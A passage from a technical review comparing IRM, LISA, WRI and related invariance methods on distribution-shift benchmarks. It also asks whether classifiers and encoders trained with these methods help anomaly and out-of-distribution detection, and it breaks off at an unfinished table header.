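| 10,000 | 84.2 / 85.2 | 25.3 / 39.6 | 33.1 / 40.7 | 37.9 / 48.5 |
| 30,000 | 90.1 / 88.8 | 30.1 / 50.4 | 32.7 / 53.0 | 39.5 / 65.0 |
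| 60,000 | 91.9 / 90.4 | 28.0 / 67.2 | 32.4 / 55.1 | 40.3 / 67.2 |

Under covariate shift, which method is more accurate changes as the dataset grows, and ERM leads by 1.5 points with all 60,000 images. Both methods still rely on colour when images are scarce. With 1,000 images, their accuracy is barely better than guessing, and they need tens of thousands before they rely more on the digit than on colour. The theorem describes what ERM learns with enough data, and ERM trained on a small dataset may be far from that.

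On the other three versions, ERM's accuracy stays below 50% however much data it gets. IRM does better than ERM only from about 10,000 images, and on the confounded version it ends not far above 50%. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing robustness to changes in data source, lists sample size among IRM's practical limits, along with how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

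IRM's 67.2% in the original column is puzzling because Ahuja and colleagues chose its penalty weight using held-out images from the training environments, where relying on colour improves accuracy. In 2021, Ahuja and colleagues repeated the original task with the same kind of validation, and IRM scored 16.5% against 17.2% for ERM. It reached 67.0% only when they tuned it on images from the test environment. The most likely explanation is the range of weights they tried. The 2020 experiment included none below 10,000, whereas the 2021 search started at 0.1, a setting that is practically ERM. If so, the choice of which weights to try mattered more than the validation used to select among them.

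### Where the theorem stops

The theorem assumes that the right function is among the candidates. If it isn't, the theorem doesn't apply, and a covariate shift can change the best available predictor even though no label changes. Suppose Y = X² and the candidates are straight lines. The best line has slope 1 when the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and slope 3 when they are spread evenly from 1 to 2. ERM fits whichever range dominates the training data.

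It also assumes that every environment covers the full range of possible inputs and that only their frequencies differ. The rebuilt Colored MNIST meets this condition because every combination of digit and colour appears in training. The assumption would fail for a camera moved to a snowfield if no training image contained snow.

With poor coverage, ERM and IRM can do equally badly. Ahuja and colleagues made a harder version in 2021 with ten classes, one per digit, each with its own colour. Every image in one training environment has its class colour, as do at least 90% of images in the other. The test colours are random. ERM reached 60.3% test accuracy and IRM 61.5%, while a network trained without any link between colour and digit reached 99.0%. At most 2,000 of the 40,000 training images could break the link, which was evidently too few for either method.

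They explain the failure with a two-feature classifier. If shape determines the label, any classifier that gives more weight to shape than to background makes no training errors in any environment, and it also satisfies the IRM constraint when the loss counts errors. Adding environments doesn't help, because these classifiers make no errors in the new ones either. They propose adding an information bottleneck, a further penalty that favours features that vary as little as possible. It raised accuracy on the ten-class task to 71.8%, with or without the IRM penalty. If the encoder is later used for anomaly detection, this compression makes it more likely to lose information that the class labels don't require.

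Ahuja and colleagues think human-labelled photographs come close to covariate shift, and suggest this as one reason why carefully tuned ERM matches IRM on standard benchmarks. Another is a lack of overlap between environments. If one environment holds photographs of birds and another holds sketches, even ideal features may fall in separate regions, which leaves no shared region where IRM can compare the environments. Encoders for anomaly detection are usually trained on human-labelled photographs too, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that pretraining them with IRM will produce a more accurate classifier.

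### When the stable features shift as well

In the rebuilt task, the mix of digits stays the same and only their colours change. Real environments often differ in content too. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals with different shares of smokers, where smoking affects the risk of lung cancer in the same way everywhere. The paper calls this an invariant covariate shift and shows that it causes problems for methods that enforce invariance with a penalty.

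VREx, a relative of IRM, penalises differences in average loss between environments. If one hospital has more of the ambiguous cases, even a perfect predictor has a higher loss there, and VREx penalises it. IRMv1 has a milder problem. Its penalty averages a gradient over a whole environment, so a violation confined to a few samples barely changes the penalty, and the method needs more data to detect it.

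Wong and colleagues' alternative, WRI, penalises differences between two environments' weighted losses. It weights each sample in environment i by how common its stable features are in environment j, and vice versa. If a predictor uses only stable features, the two losses are equal, because both weight each combination of those features by the product of its frequencies in i and j. However, WRI has to estimate these frequencies while it is still learning which features are stable.

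They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST in which they flipped 5% of the labels for the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 and 25% for the others. In a second version, they also put 65% of the four low-noise digits in one training environment and 5% in the other.

| Method | Accuracy, same digit mix (%) | Accuracy, different digit mixes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| IRM | 67.2 | 61.3 |
| VREx | 67.4 | 58.2 |
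| WRI | 75.1 | 74.7 |

The drop for VREx is well outside the standard errors, and a calculation on a simplified version of the data confirms the cause. With different digit mixes, VREx's penalty is 0.0011 for a predictor that reads only the digit and 0.0004 for one that reads only the colour, so minimising the penalty favours the colour predictor. The evidence on IRM is weaker because its standard errors of 2.7 and 4.7 points are large relative to its drop of 5.9. Wong and colleagues also selected every model using images from the test environment. On five real-image datasets, where they trained only a small network on frozen features, WRI's average lead over ERM shrank to half a point (62.5% against 62.0%), and IRM came last at 60.1%.

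### Why a detector is a different case

Neither paper proves anything about anomaly detectors. What follows is an inference from the definitions.

A covariate shift leaves P(Y | X), the classifier's target, unchanged, but an anomaly detector has no labels from which to learn it. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes anomaly detection as finding the regions where normal data have low density, whether or not the method computes a density explicitly. The detector's target is therefore the distribution of normal inputs, which a covariate shift changes.

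Suppose an encoder outputs one content feature and one style feature, independent of each other and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 on the training images. An anomaly 3 units from the mean in content has about 1/90 the density of a typical image. A normal image from a new camera that shifts style by 4 units has about 1/3,000 the density. A classifier that gives style no weight handles both cameras equally well, but the detector ranks the normal image as far more abnormal than the anomaly.

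So the tie between ERM and IRM doesn't carry over, since networks that predict equally well can still differ in how much style their features keep. IRM's constraint doesn't force the encoder to discard style either. Under covariate shift, an encoder that passes on the entire input, background included, satisfies the constraint perfectly because E[Y | X] is the same in every environment. If IRM pretraining does remove style from the features, the cause is something other than the invariance principle. Even an encoder that keeps only content leaves a detector exposed to the shifts that Wong and colleagues study, since a normal variant that was rare in training still looks unusual when it becomes common.

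The argument treats detectors as density estimators, which is an idealisation. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that on natural images, estimating the normal region directly doesn't have the theoretically expected advantage over training a classifier. A detector built as a classifier might inherit more of a classifier's robustness.

Wong and colleagues trained networks on the standard Colored MNIST, then tested whether the networks could pick out mirrored digits among ordinary ones in the test environment, using low confidence as the anomaly score. The AUROC was 0.539 for ERM and 0.565 for IRM, a gap within the standard errors. The test was hard for both methods because classifier confidence is a cruder score than a distance between features, and a quarter of the training labels were noise. Still, IRM detected anomalies barely better than ERM, despite leading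 it by roughly fifty points as a classifier on Colored MNIST.

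## LISA and IRM on natural and subpopulation shifts

IRM adds a penalty to the loss, while LISA keeps the ordinary loss and changes the training images. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed LISA in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* because penalties like IRM's can make a network hard to train and tend to help on some datasets but fail on others. Most of their tests used photographs, tissue slides and text, so the results also show how IRM performs outside artificial tasks like Colored MNIST.

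### How LISA blends samples

LISA builds on mixup, an older augmentation that trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of samples. If two samples have inputs xᵢ and xⱼ and labels yᵢ and yⱼ, the blended sample is

x = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, with label y = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The ratio λ is random, and Yao and colleagues draw it from a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which covers 0 to 1 and peaks at one half. Ordinary mixup pairs samples at random, while LISA uses one of two rules:

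- **Same label:** the partner has the same class but comes from a different environment.
- **Same environment:** the partner comes from the same environment but has a different class.

At each training step, LISA draws a batch of samples and picks the same-label rule with probability p_sel or the same-environment rule otherwise. It then pairs each sample with another according to that rule, blends each pair and updates the network with the usual loss, which has no term for invariance. LISA needs class labels and at least two classes. In anomaly detection, it can therefore only be used to pretrain the encoder, because the detector's training data contain only normal samples.

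The Waterbirds dataset contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. We can represent each image with two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, using +1 for water and −1 for land. A waterbird on water is then (1, 1) and a waterbird on land is (1, −1). Blending them under the same-label rule with λ = 0.7 gives (1, 0.4), which changes the background but keeps the label "waterbird". Blending the first image with a landbird on water, (−1, 1), under the same-environment rule gives (0.4, 1), which keeps the background but changes the label to 70% waterbird and 30% landbird.

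A small regression example shows how blending changes what a model learns. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the bird feature equals the label plus noise of variance 1, and the background matches the label 95% of the time. The best linear prediction from the original data gives the bird a weight of 0.16 and the background a weight of 0.76. After same-label blending, the background averages zero in both classes, so its weight falls to 0 and the bird's rises to 0.63. Same-environment blending also gives the background a weight of 0, but the bird's weight is only 0.25 because the blended labels are less extreme.

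Yao and colleagues show that ordinary mixup doesn't change the weights a linear model learns, because blending random pairs shrinks the variation of the inputs and their covariance with the label by the same factor. They also prove that LISA has a lower worst-group error than ERM or ordinary mixup in a model with two environments and normally distributed features, if the environment correlates strongly enough with the label.

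In LISA, p_sel is a hyperparameter. It was 0.5 on Waterbirds and two other datasets with two environments each, and 1 everywhere else, so LISA used only same-label pairs there. On several image datasets, LISA used CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into the other, instead of averaging pixels.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

A subpopulation shift changes how common each environment is without introducing new ones. Researchers usually measure its effect by dividing the test data into groups, one for each combination of class and environment, and reporting accuracy on the worst group. Besides Waterbirds, Yao and colleagues used CelebA and CivilComments. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity is blond, and the environment is the person's gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic comments, and the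 environment is the demographic group a comment mentions.

The table gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent. Upweighting is ordinary training that draws rare groups or classes more often.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0 / 63.7 | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.2 / 56.0 |
| Upweighting | 95.1 / 88.0 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 89.8 / 69.2 |
| IRM | 87.5 / 75.6 | 94.0 / 77.8 | 88.8 / 66.3 |
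| LISA | 91.8 / 89.2 | 92.4 / 89.3 | 89.2 / 72.6 |

The average is a better proxy for in-distribution performance on some datasets than on others. It works on CivilComments because the training and test comments come from a random split of the same set of articles. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, uses the average this way.

On Waterbirds, the average is weighted towards the common groups. If all four groups counted equally, ERM, with 63.7% accuracy on its worst group, could average at most 90.9%. Its average is 97.0%, which is possible only if the worst group has a weight of about 8% or less. Birds on the "wrong" background make up 5% of the training images, so the average is probably close to in-distribution accuracy. But in the version of Colored MNIST that Yao and colleagues used, the test images reverse the link between colour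 and label, so ERM's average of 27.8% is an out-of-distribution result.

With that reading, IRM on Waterbirds lost 9.5 points in-distribution and gained 11.9 on the worst group. LISA lost 5.2 and gained 25.5, while upweighting lost 1.9 and gained 24.3. LISA's 1.2-point lead over upweighting on the worst group is no larger than the variation between training runs, so upweighting looks like the better trade-off on this dataset. LISA has a clearer advantage on CelebA and CivilComments, where it beats upweighting by 6.0 and 3.4 points on the worst group, though its average accuracy is about half a point lower. IRM has lower worst-group accuracy than upweighting on all three datasets.

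Even on CivilComments, the penalty contributes little to IRM's gain over ERM. Koh and colleagues, who report the same 66.3%, added the penalty to a training procedure that already sampled four groups equally, and that procedure reached 66.2% without the penalty.

### New hospitals and new experiments

Anomaly detectors often have to work in environments that were absent from training, which is a harder problem than a change in proportions. Three of the WILDS datasets test this with images:

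- Camelyon17 contains small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to detect tumour tissue. The training patches come from three hospitals. The test patches come from another, which Koh and colleagues chose because its slides look the most distinctive.
- RxRx1 contains microscope images of human cells, and the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Training uses 33 experimental batches and testing uses 14 others.
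- FMoW contains satellite images of buildings and land, with 62 categories. The training images are from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. The score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.

The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between training runs.

| Method | Camelyon17 | RxRx1 | FMoW, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.3 ± 6.4 | 29.9 ± 0.4 | 32.3 ± 1.3 |
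| IRM | 64.2 ± 8.1 | 8.2 ± 1.1 | 30.0 ± 1.4 |
| LISA | 77.1 ± 6.5 | 31.9 ± 0.8 | 35.5 ± 0.7 |

LISA is ahead on all three, but the Camelyon17 results vary so much that the error bars overlap. Each Camelyon17 figure averages ten runs, so the standard error of LISA's 6.8-point lead over ERM is about 2.9 points, and the lead is probably real. But if the scores are roughly normally distributed, a single LISA run would beat a single ERM run only about three times in four.

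Which method leads also depends on the hospital. Koh and colleagues set aside a fourth hospital for validation, and on its slides the order is reversed, with IRM at 86.2%, ERM at 84.9% and LISA at 81.8%. Two unseen hospitals are too few to establish which method would do better on a third.

Differences in training may also account for some of the gap. The ERM and IRM figures in Yao and colleagues exactly match those Koh and colleagues report in WILDS, so they evidently come from there, while the LISA runs had their own settings. Yao and colleagues describe their Camelyon17 network as pretrained and trained it for at most two epochs, whereas Koh and colleagues started from random weights and trained for up to five.

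LISA didn't use the environment labels on any of these three datasets. Yao and colleagues found that it did best when it paired samples of the same class regardless of environment. They suggest this is because environment and class are almost unrelated in these data. On a scale from 0 to 1, their association is 0.0004 on Camelyon17, 0.007 on RxRx1 and 0.11 on FMoW, against 0.87 on Waterbirds. Many pairs still cross environments by chance. Most RxRx1 treatments have just one training image per batch, so a different image of the same treatment has to come from another batch. If the three Camelyon17 hospitals were equally large, two thirds of the pairs would mix hospitals. Even so, the results provide little evidence about the value of environment labels.

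RxRx1 also has a proper in-distribution test, on new images from the training batches. LISA scored 41.2% there and ERM 35.9%, so LISA gained 5.3 points in-distribution but only 2.0 out-of-distribution. The drop between the two tests was 6.0 points for ERM and 9.3 for LISA. If LISA worked mainly by removing batch-specific features, its drop should have been smaller than ERM's, so the gains look more like the general benefit of a good augmentation.

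Training on a little data from the new environment can help more than either IRM or LISA. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the Camelyon17 training set, ERM's accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

### What IRM costs as a classifier

WILDS reports in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores for the same trained networks, so any drop in performance from using IRM is easy to see. The clearest case is iWildCam, the collection of wildlife photographs that Smeu and colleagues later used for anomaly detection. The classifier must name the species in each photograph or recognise that there is none. It is trained on photographs from 243 cameras, then tested on photographs those cameras took on other days and on photographs from 48 other cameras. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, so the 48 test cameras shouldn't be systematically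 harder.

Their main score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. In the table, "in" and "out" mean in-distribution and out-of-distribution, and all scores are percentages.

| Dataset and score | ERM, in | ERM, out | IRM, in | IRM, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 22.4 | 15.1 |
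| iWildCam, accuracy | 75.7 | 71.6 | 59.9 | 59.8 |
| RxRx1, accuracy | 35.9 | 29.9 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 91.6 | 64.2 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 59.7 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

IRM is worse than ERM in every comparison. On iWildCam, its macro F1 is about half of ERM's on both familiar and unfamiliar cameras. IRM's accuracy is almost the same on the two groups of cameras, but ERM scores higher on each, so the small gap isn't a sign of successful invariance.

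The damage must come mostly from IRM's penalty rather than from the sampling. For IRM, Koh and colleagues gave every camera equal weight, although some cameras took thousands of photographs and others only a few. They sampled in the same way for CORAL, a method that penalises differences between environments in the means and covariances of the features. CORAL scored 43.5 in-distribution and 32.8 out-of-distribution in macro F1, close to ERM on both.

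Koh and colleagues suspect a flaw in how the code estimates that penalty. It splits an environment's samples in each batch into two halves and multiplies the halves' gradients to estimate the square of the true gradient. This can go wrong in small environments. Suppose a camera has only two images, with gradients of +1 and −1. The average gradient is zero, so the penalty should be zero, but the product of the halves is −1. The negative penalty then lowers the training loss because of a difference that is only noise. With the benchmark's default of eight images per camera and batches of 16, each training step on iWildCam covers only two cameras. Koh and colleagues say the explanation needs more investigation.

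IRM falls furthest behind ERM where environments have few samples per class. OGB-MolPCBA, a WILDS dataset of molecules, has 44,930 training environments with an average of 7.8 molecules each. On the training molecules, IRM reached an average precision of 15.9%, compared with 36.1% for ERM, so it failed to fit even the data it was trained on. The gap was much smaller on Camelyon17 and FMoW, but on both datasets tuning selected the lowest penalty weight available, which suggests that IRM did best there when it stayed close to ERM.

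Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached a similar conclusion in 2020 with DomainBed, a benchmark that gives every method the same tuning procedure. Carefully tuned ERM matched the specialised methods on its image datasets, and Koh and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with this. On DomainBed, models chosen by their performance on the training environments did better in new environments than models chosen on a separate held-out environment, whereas on WILDS, choosing on held-out environments worked as well or better. One likely reason is that WILDS has many related environments, such as hundreds of cameras, while DomainBed has a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photographs.

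Two evaluations from 2026 are more favourable to IRM, though not uniformly. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) compared several methods on Waterbirds and on Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures in which breed and background are correlated in the training data. They tuned each method with 20 random trials. The table gives average and worst-group accuracy in percent.

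| Method | Waterbirds | Spawrious, easy | Spawrious, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.9 / 23.7 | 91.0 / 84.1 | 77.4 / 54.9 |
| IRM | 89.2 / 84.4 | 93.0 / 86.2 | 64.7 / 35.2 |
| CORAL | 90.0 / 85.4 | 93.1 / 86.4 | 76.7 / 53.7 |

Sampling may explain much of IRM's very large lead over ERM on Waterbirds, because IRM sampled environments equally while ERM drew its training images at random. CORAL and three other methods that also sampled environments equally all finished within two points of IRM. ERM's average accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 points. On the hard version of Spawrious, CORAL is about level with ERM, and IRM is far below both. Sampling can't explain IRM's lower score there, because CORAL used the same sampling.

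*Domain Generalization for Time Series* (Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues, 2026) predicts the strength of damaging vibrations at a drill bit from a minute of surface measurements, treating each well as an environment. On wells absent from training, IRM improved on the baseline by 8%, and a method that trains features so that the well can't be identified from them improved on it by 10%. The target is continuous, which IRM can handle, but LISA's pairing rules would first need a definition of when two samples have the same label.

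### Mixing or resampling

Yao and colleagues attribute LISA's gains to its choice of which samples to mix, which breaks the link between environment and label. To check this, they compared LISA with ordinary mixup and with in-group mixup, which mixes only samples of the same class from the same environment. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
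|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixup | 56.2 | 46.4 | 67.2 |
| Upweighting alone | 88.0 | 83.3 | 69.2 |
| Ordinary mixup with upweighting | 85.6 | 88.0 | 66.1 |
| In-group mixup with upweighting | 87.1 | 87.8 | 69.3 |
| LISA | 89.2 | 89.3 | 72.6 |

Ordinary mixup is worse than ERM on Waterbirds and CelebA, so blending alone doesn't explain LISA's results. Adding upweighting to mixup closes most of the gap with LISA, which then leads the better of the two mixup variants by 2.1 points on Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 3.3 on CivilComments. LISA also had a form of upweighting in these experiments, because Yao and colleagues drew a separate batch from each group at every training step.

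Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) point out in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* that the pairing rules change the balance of the training data even without such batches. A rule that requires a partner from another class or environment repeatedly selects images from the rare groups. The table shows this effect for Waterbirds, which has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. It gives each group's share of the training samples, in percent, when every image gets one partner and both count.

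| Pairing rule | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 73.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| Same label, other background | 38.4 | 38.4 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Same background, other label | 37.1 | 12.9 | 37.1 | 12.9 |

Under either rule, the background carries no information about the class even before any images are blended. The second rule also makes the two classes equally common by using each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 63 times per pass through the data, which has much the same effect as upweighting them.

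To separate the effect of blending from that of resampling, Teney and colleagues chose pairs by LISA's rules and others, but put both examples into the batch unblended and dropped half of the batch at random to keep its size constant. They reran every method in a single codebase because published results for supposedly identical methods varied considerably. On Waterbirds, the best form of selective mixup did no better than sampling all four groups equally, and they attribute its gain there entirely to resampling. On CivilComments, the best pairing rule worked better without blending than with it.

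Blending did help in other cases, such as on a collection of American yearbook portraits from different periods. There, mixing images of the same class clearly beat ERM, even though this mixing alone doesn't change the balance of the data. Combining it with equal sampling of the classes gave the best result.

Resampling helps when the training data are less balanced than the test data, as they were in all five datasets that Teney and colleagues studied. When they swapped the training and test periods of the yearbook portraits, making the test data the less balanced set, the methods that had helped became harmful. Similarly, when Yao and colleagues balanced the groups in advance, LISA scored 87.1% on Waterbirds and ERM 88.1%. A pretraining set in which every camera sees much the same animals would leave resampling little to correct.

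Resampling can't explain LISA's results on Camelyon17, RxRx1 and FMoW, because LISA paired samples there by class alone, which leaves the proportions of the training data unchanged. The obvious alternative explanation is blending, and on Camelyon17 it seems to matter little whether the blended samples come from different hospitals. In-group mixup, which blended samples only within hospitals, reached 75.5% on that dataset, a gain of 5.2 points over ERM, compared with 6.8 for LISA.

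The same comparison on RxRx1 doesn't show as clearly how much crossing batches helps. LISA scored much higher than in-group mixup (31.9% against 24.4%), but most treatments have only one image per batch, so in-group mixup can do little except blend an image with itself. That amounts to ordinary training and should have scored close to ERM's 29.9%. The shortfall suggests that the borrowed ERM result and the new runs differ in more than the augmentation. For example, the learning rate was ten times higher in the LISA experiments than in WILDS.

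### How much style stays in the features

A detector uses only the encoder's features, which Yao and colleagues also measured directly. They estimated how much the distribution of features just before the final classification step differs between environments for samples of the same class.

Compared with ERM, LISA reduced this difference by 47% on Waterbirds and IRM reduced it by 33%. On Camelyon17, LISA reduced it by only 8% and IRM by 0.5%. These estimates are rough because distributions of high-dimensional features are hard to compare, and on Colored MNIST the same measure gives values in the tens or hundreds of millions. Still, they suggest that both methods remove more style when it is strongly linked to the label than when the link is weak, as it is between hospital and tumour in Camelyon17.

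## Classifiers trained for invariance and used as detectors

The most direct way to combine an invariance method with a detector is to train a classifier with the method and flag any input on which the classifier behaves unusually. The normal data must have several labelled classes, and an anomaly is an input that belongs to none of them. Researchers have tried this with IRM and several related methods, but the experiments described here don't include LISA.

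### Confidence and distance

Softmax converts a classifier's logits into class probabilities that sum to 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the largest of these probabilities as a detection score. The lower this maximum softmax probability, the more likely the input is unfamiliar. The probability can be misleading on its own, since their digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%. But real digits tended to score even higher, so the AUROC for telling digits from noise was still 0.90.

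Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure distance in the classifier's features instead. They compute the mean feature vector μ꜀ of each class c, and a single covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around these means. An input x with features f(x) has a squared Mahalanobis distance from class c of

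(f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀),

and its anomaly score is the distance to the nearest class. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which images of the same class hardly vary.

Softmax confidence and the distance score can disagree sharply. Suppose two equally common classes have means of −1 and 1 on a single feature x, with variance 1 within each class. The logit for the second class is then 2x. A typical image at x = 1 gets a confidence of 88%, while an image at x = 10 gets almost 100%, although it is unlike anything in the training data. Its squared distance from the nearest class mean is 81, compared with 0 for the typical image. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on pictures of house numbers, the AUROC was 0.899 with softmax confidence and 0.939 with the basic distance score.

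Because IRMv1 penalises the classifier's output, any effect on detection should be easiest to see with a confidence score.

### Accuracy and detection on the same networks

In *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021) tested the same networks on both classification and anomaly detection. Their coloured digits always have the correct label, unlike those in Colored MNIST. Each digit from 1 to 9 has its own colour in 80% of its training images and one of ten other colours in the rest. They left zero out of training and used it as the anomaly. Two harder datasets use objects cut out of photographs, such as boats, dogs and buses, with motorcycles as the anomaly. One places the objects on coloured backgrounds and the other on scenes such as beaches.

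They measured accuracy on images with the same mix of colours as in training, images with new colours, and images with swapped colours, where each object has a colour that usually belongs to another class. For detection, they used low softmax confidence as the anomaly score to pick out the unseen class in familiar colours from known classes in new colours. They scored detection by average precision, the share of flagged images that are real anomalies, averaged over thresholds. About one test image in ten is an anomaly, so guessing gives about 10%, and the worst possible ranking gives about 5%.

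The methods received no environment labels. Ahmed and colleagues trained a network by ERM for one epoch, then used a second network to split each class into the two groups that maximised the IRMv1 penalty. Since the first network relied on colour, the split mostly separated images in the usual colour from the others. The split matched the true groups for 97% of the digits, 98% of the objects on colours and 80% of the objects on scenes.

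Besides IRMv1 and VREx, they tested these methods:

- **Reweighting** gives less weight to images in the usual colour.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight to whichever group has the higher loss.
- **cMMD** matches the distribution of features between the two groups within each class.
- **PGI**, their own method, matches the average predicted probabilities between the two groups within each class.

They also applied IRMv1, VREx and Group DRO separately within each class. The table gives all results, in percent, for the digits and the objects on colours.

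| Method | Digits: same colours | New | Swapped | Detection | Objects: same colours | New | Swapped | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 99.6 | 53.3 | 38.7 | 7.7 | 90.6 | 26.8 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| IRMv1 | 99.5 | 63.2 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 91.6 | 32.3 | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| VREx | 99.0 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 15.5 | 91.7 | 36.6 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Group DRO | 89.5 | 70.5 | 79.2 | 35.2 | 43.1 | 41.3 | 43.2 | 20.1 |
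| Reweighting | 98.5 | 75.0 | 84.9 | 28.6 | 42.4 | 47.6 | 49.1 | 18.2 |
| IRMv1 by class | 99.4 | 65.8 | 61.1 | 14.2 | 91.5 | 31.1 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| VREx by class | 98.6 | 74.4 | 80.0 | 22.0 | 74.8 | 32.3 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Group DRO by class | 95.7 | 75.4 | 81.1 | 26.6 | 41.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 21.8 |
| cMMD | 99.4 | 97.2 | 97.9 | 78.3 | 89.9 | 55.0 | 27.4 | 8.8 |
| PGI | 99.1 | 98.6 | 98.5 | 89.4 | 78.2 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 18.8 |

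On the digits, IRMv1 raises detection from below chance to just above it, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the objects, its detection score is close to the worst possible, so it ranks nearly every motorcycle as more normal than the known objects. On scenes, no method helps much. Detection is 9.2% for ERM, 9.4% for IRMv1 and 11.1% for PGI, the best of the ten.

Detection rises and falls with accuracy on swapped colours, probably because a network that relies on colour will confidently classify a zero as whichever digit usually has that colour. On the digits, the methods rank in the same order on both measures, except for Group DRO. Accuracy on new colours is a weaker guide to detection. On the objects, cMMD is more accurate on new colours than Group DRO but less than half as good at detection.

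In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to detection performance. ERM and cMMD differ by 0.2 points in accuracy on familiar digits but by about 70 points in detection. PGI detects much better on the digits and loses only half a point of in-distribution accuracy, but on the objects every method with a detection score above 10% loses at least 12 points of in-distribution accuracy.

The detection test favours invariance because the normal images have new colours while the anomalies have familiar ones. A network can fail it by being too unsure about a normal 7 in a new colour or too sure about an anomalous zero. Ahmed and colleagues didn't test detection with familiar colours on both normal images and anomalies, so their results can't show what a detector loses in-distribution when it is trained for invariance.

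IRMv1's weakness here fits the theory that, under covariate shift, IRM's constraint lets a network keep colour in its features. cMMD is stricter because it requires images of the same class to have similarly distributed features in both groups. PGI's constraint is weaker, and a network could also satisfy it by fitting every training image perfectly, so PGI's success probably depends on how the penalty affects the network earlier in training.

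These results also depend on the images used for tuning. For the table, Ahmed and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation images with new and swapped colours. When they used only in-distribution images, PGI's detection score on the digits fell from 89.4% to 11.8%. On the objects, its in-distribution accuracy recovered to 91.9% but its detection score dropped to 5.9%, so both the accuracy loss and the detection gain disappeared. Validation on new colours alone preserved much of the detection gain, with scores of 76.0% on the digits and 15.7% on the objects. Tuning therefore needs examples of some shift, though not of the exact one expected later.

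Changing the training data helped more than most of the methods did. When the 20% of digits in unusual colours had the other digits' colours instead of ten new ones, ERM reached 97.6% accuracy on swapped colours and 46.6% in detection. Only cMMD and PGI detected anomalies better, and ERM needed neither groups nor a penalty.

### Unfamiliar objects on familiar backgrounds

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied detection when anomalies and normal images share styles. They call an unfamiliar input "spurious" if it has a familiar style but none of the known content, such as a lake with no bird. A "non-spurious" input has neither, such as a photograph of a house number given to a bird classifier.

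They trained classifiers on three datasets and tested each on both kinds of input:

- On Waterbirds, the spurious inputs were empty land and water scenes.
- On CelebA, the task was to recognise grey hair, and 83% of the grey-haired people in training were men. The spurious inputs were bald men.
- On a set of zeros and ones with coloured backgrounds, the spurious inputs were other digits on the same colours.

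With ERM, a stronger correlation between bird and background made empty scenes harder to detect. The AUROC fell from 0.885 when the background matched the bird 50% of the time to 0.810 at 70% and 0.798 at 90%. These figures use the energy score, which combines all of a classifier's logits into one number. The classifiers labelled 94% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of the empty land scenes as landbirds. Even when bird and background were unrelated, a threshold that accepted 95% of the bird photographs also accepted 60% of the empty scenes.

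Scoring inputs by distance instead of confidence almost solves the non-spurious case but not the spurious one. The table gives the AUROC for ERM classifiers trained with a strong correlation.

| Training data | Spurious, confidence | Spurious, distance | Non-spurious, confidence | Non-spurious, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.778 | 0.887 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| Waterbirds | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.923 | 0.995 |
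| CelebA | 0.682 | 0.831 | 0.902 | 0.989 |

Ming and colleagues then retrained the classifiers with five invariance methods. Two of these, DANN and CDANN, are adversarial. DANN trains a second network to predict the environment from the features, and trains the encoder to prevent this. CDANN does the same within each class. The table shows the AUROC on spurious inputs, computed with the energy score, and the in-distribution accuracy in percent.

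| Method | Waterbirds, AUROC | Waterbirds, accuracy | CelebA, AUROC | CelebA, accuracy |
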